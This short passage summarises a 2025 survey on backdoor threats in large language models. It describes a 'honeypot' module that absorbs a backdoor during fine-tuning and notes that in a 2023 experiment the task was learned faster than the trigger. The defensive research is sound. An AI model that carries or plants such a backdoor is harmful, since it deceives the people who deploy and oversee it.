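*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes a defense that attaches a "honeypot" module to a pretrained language model instead of ranking examples. The module absorbs the backdoor during fine-tuning while the rest of the network learns the task. This should work best when the backdoor is easier to learn than the task. In the 2023 experiment, the task was easier to learn, since validation accuracy rose much faster than trigger success.
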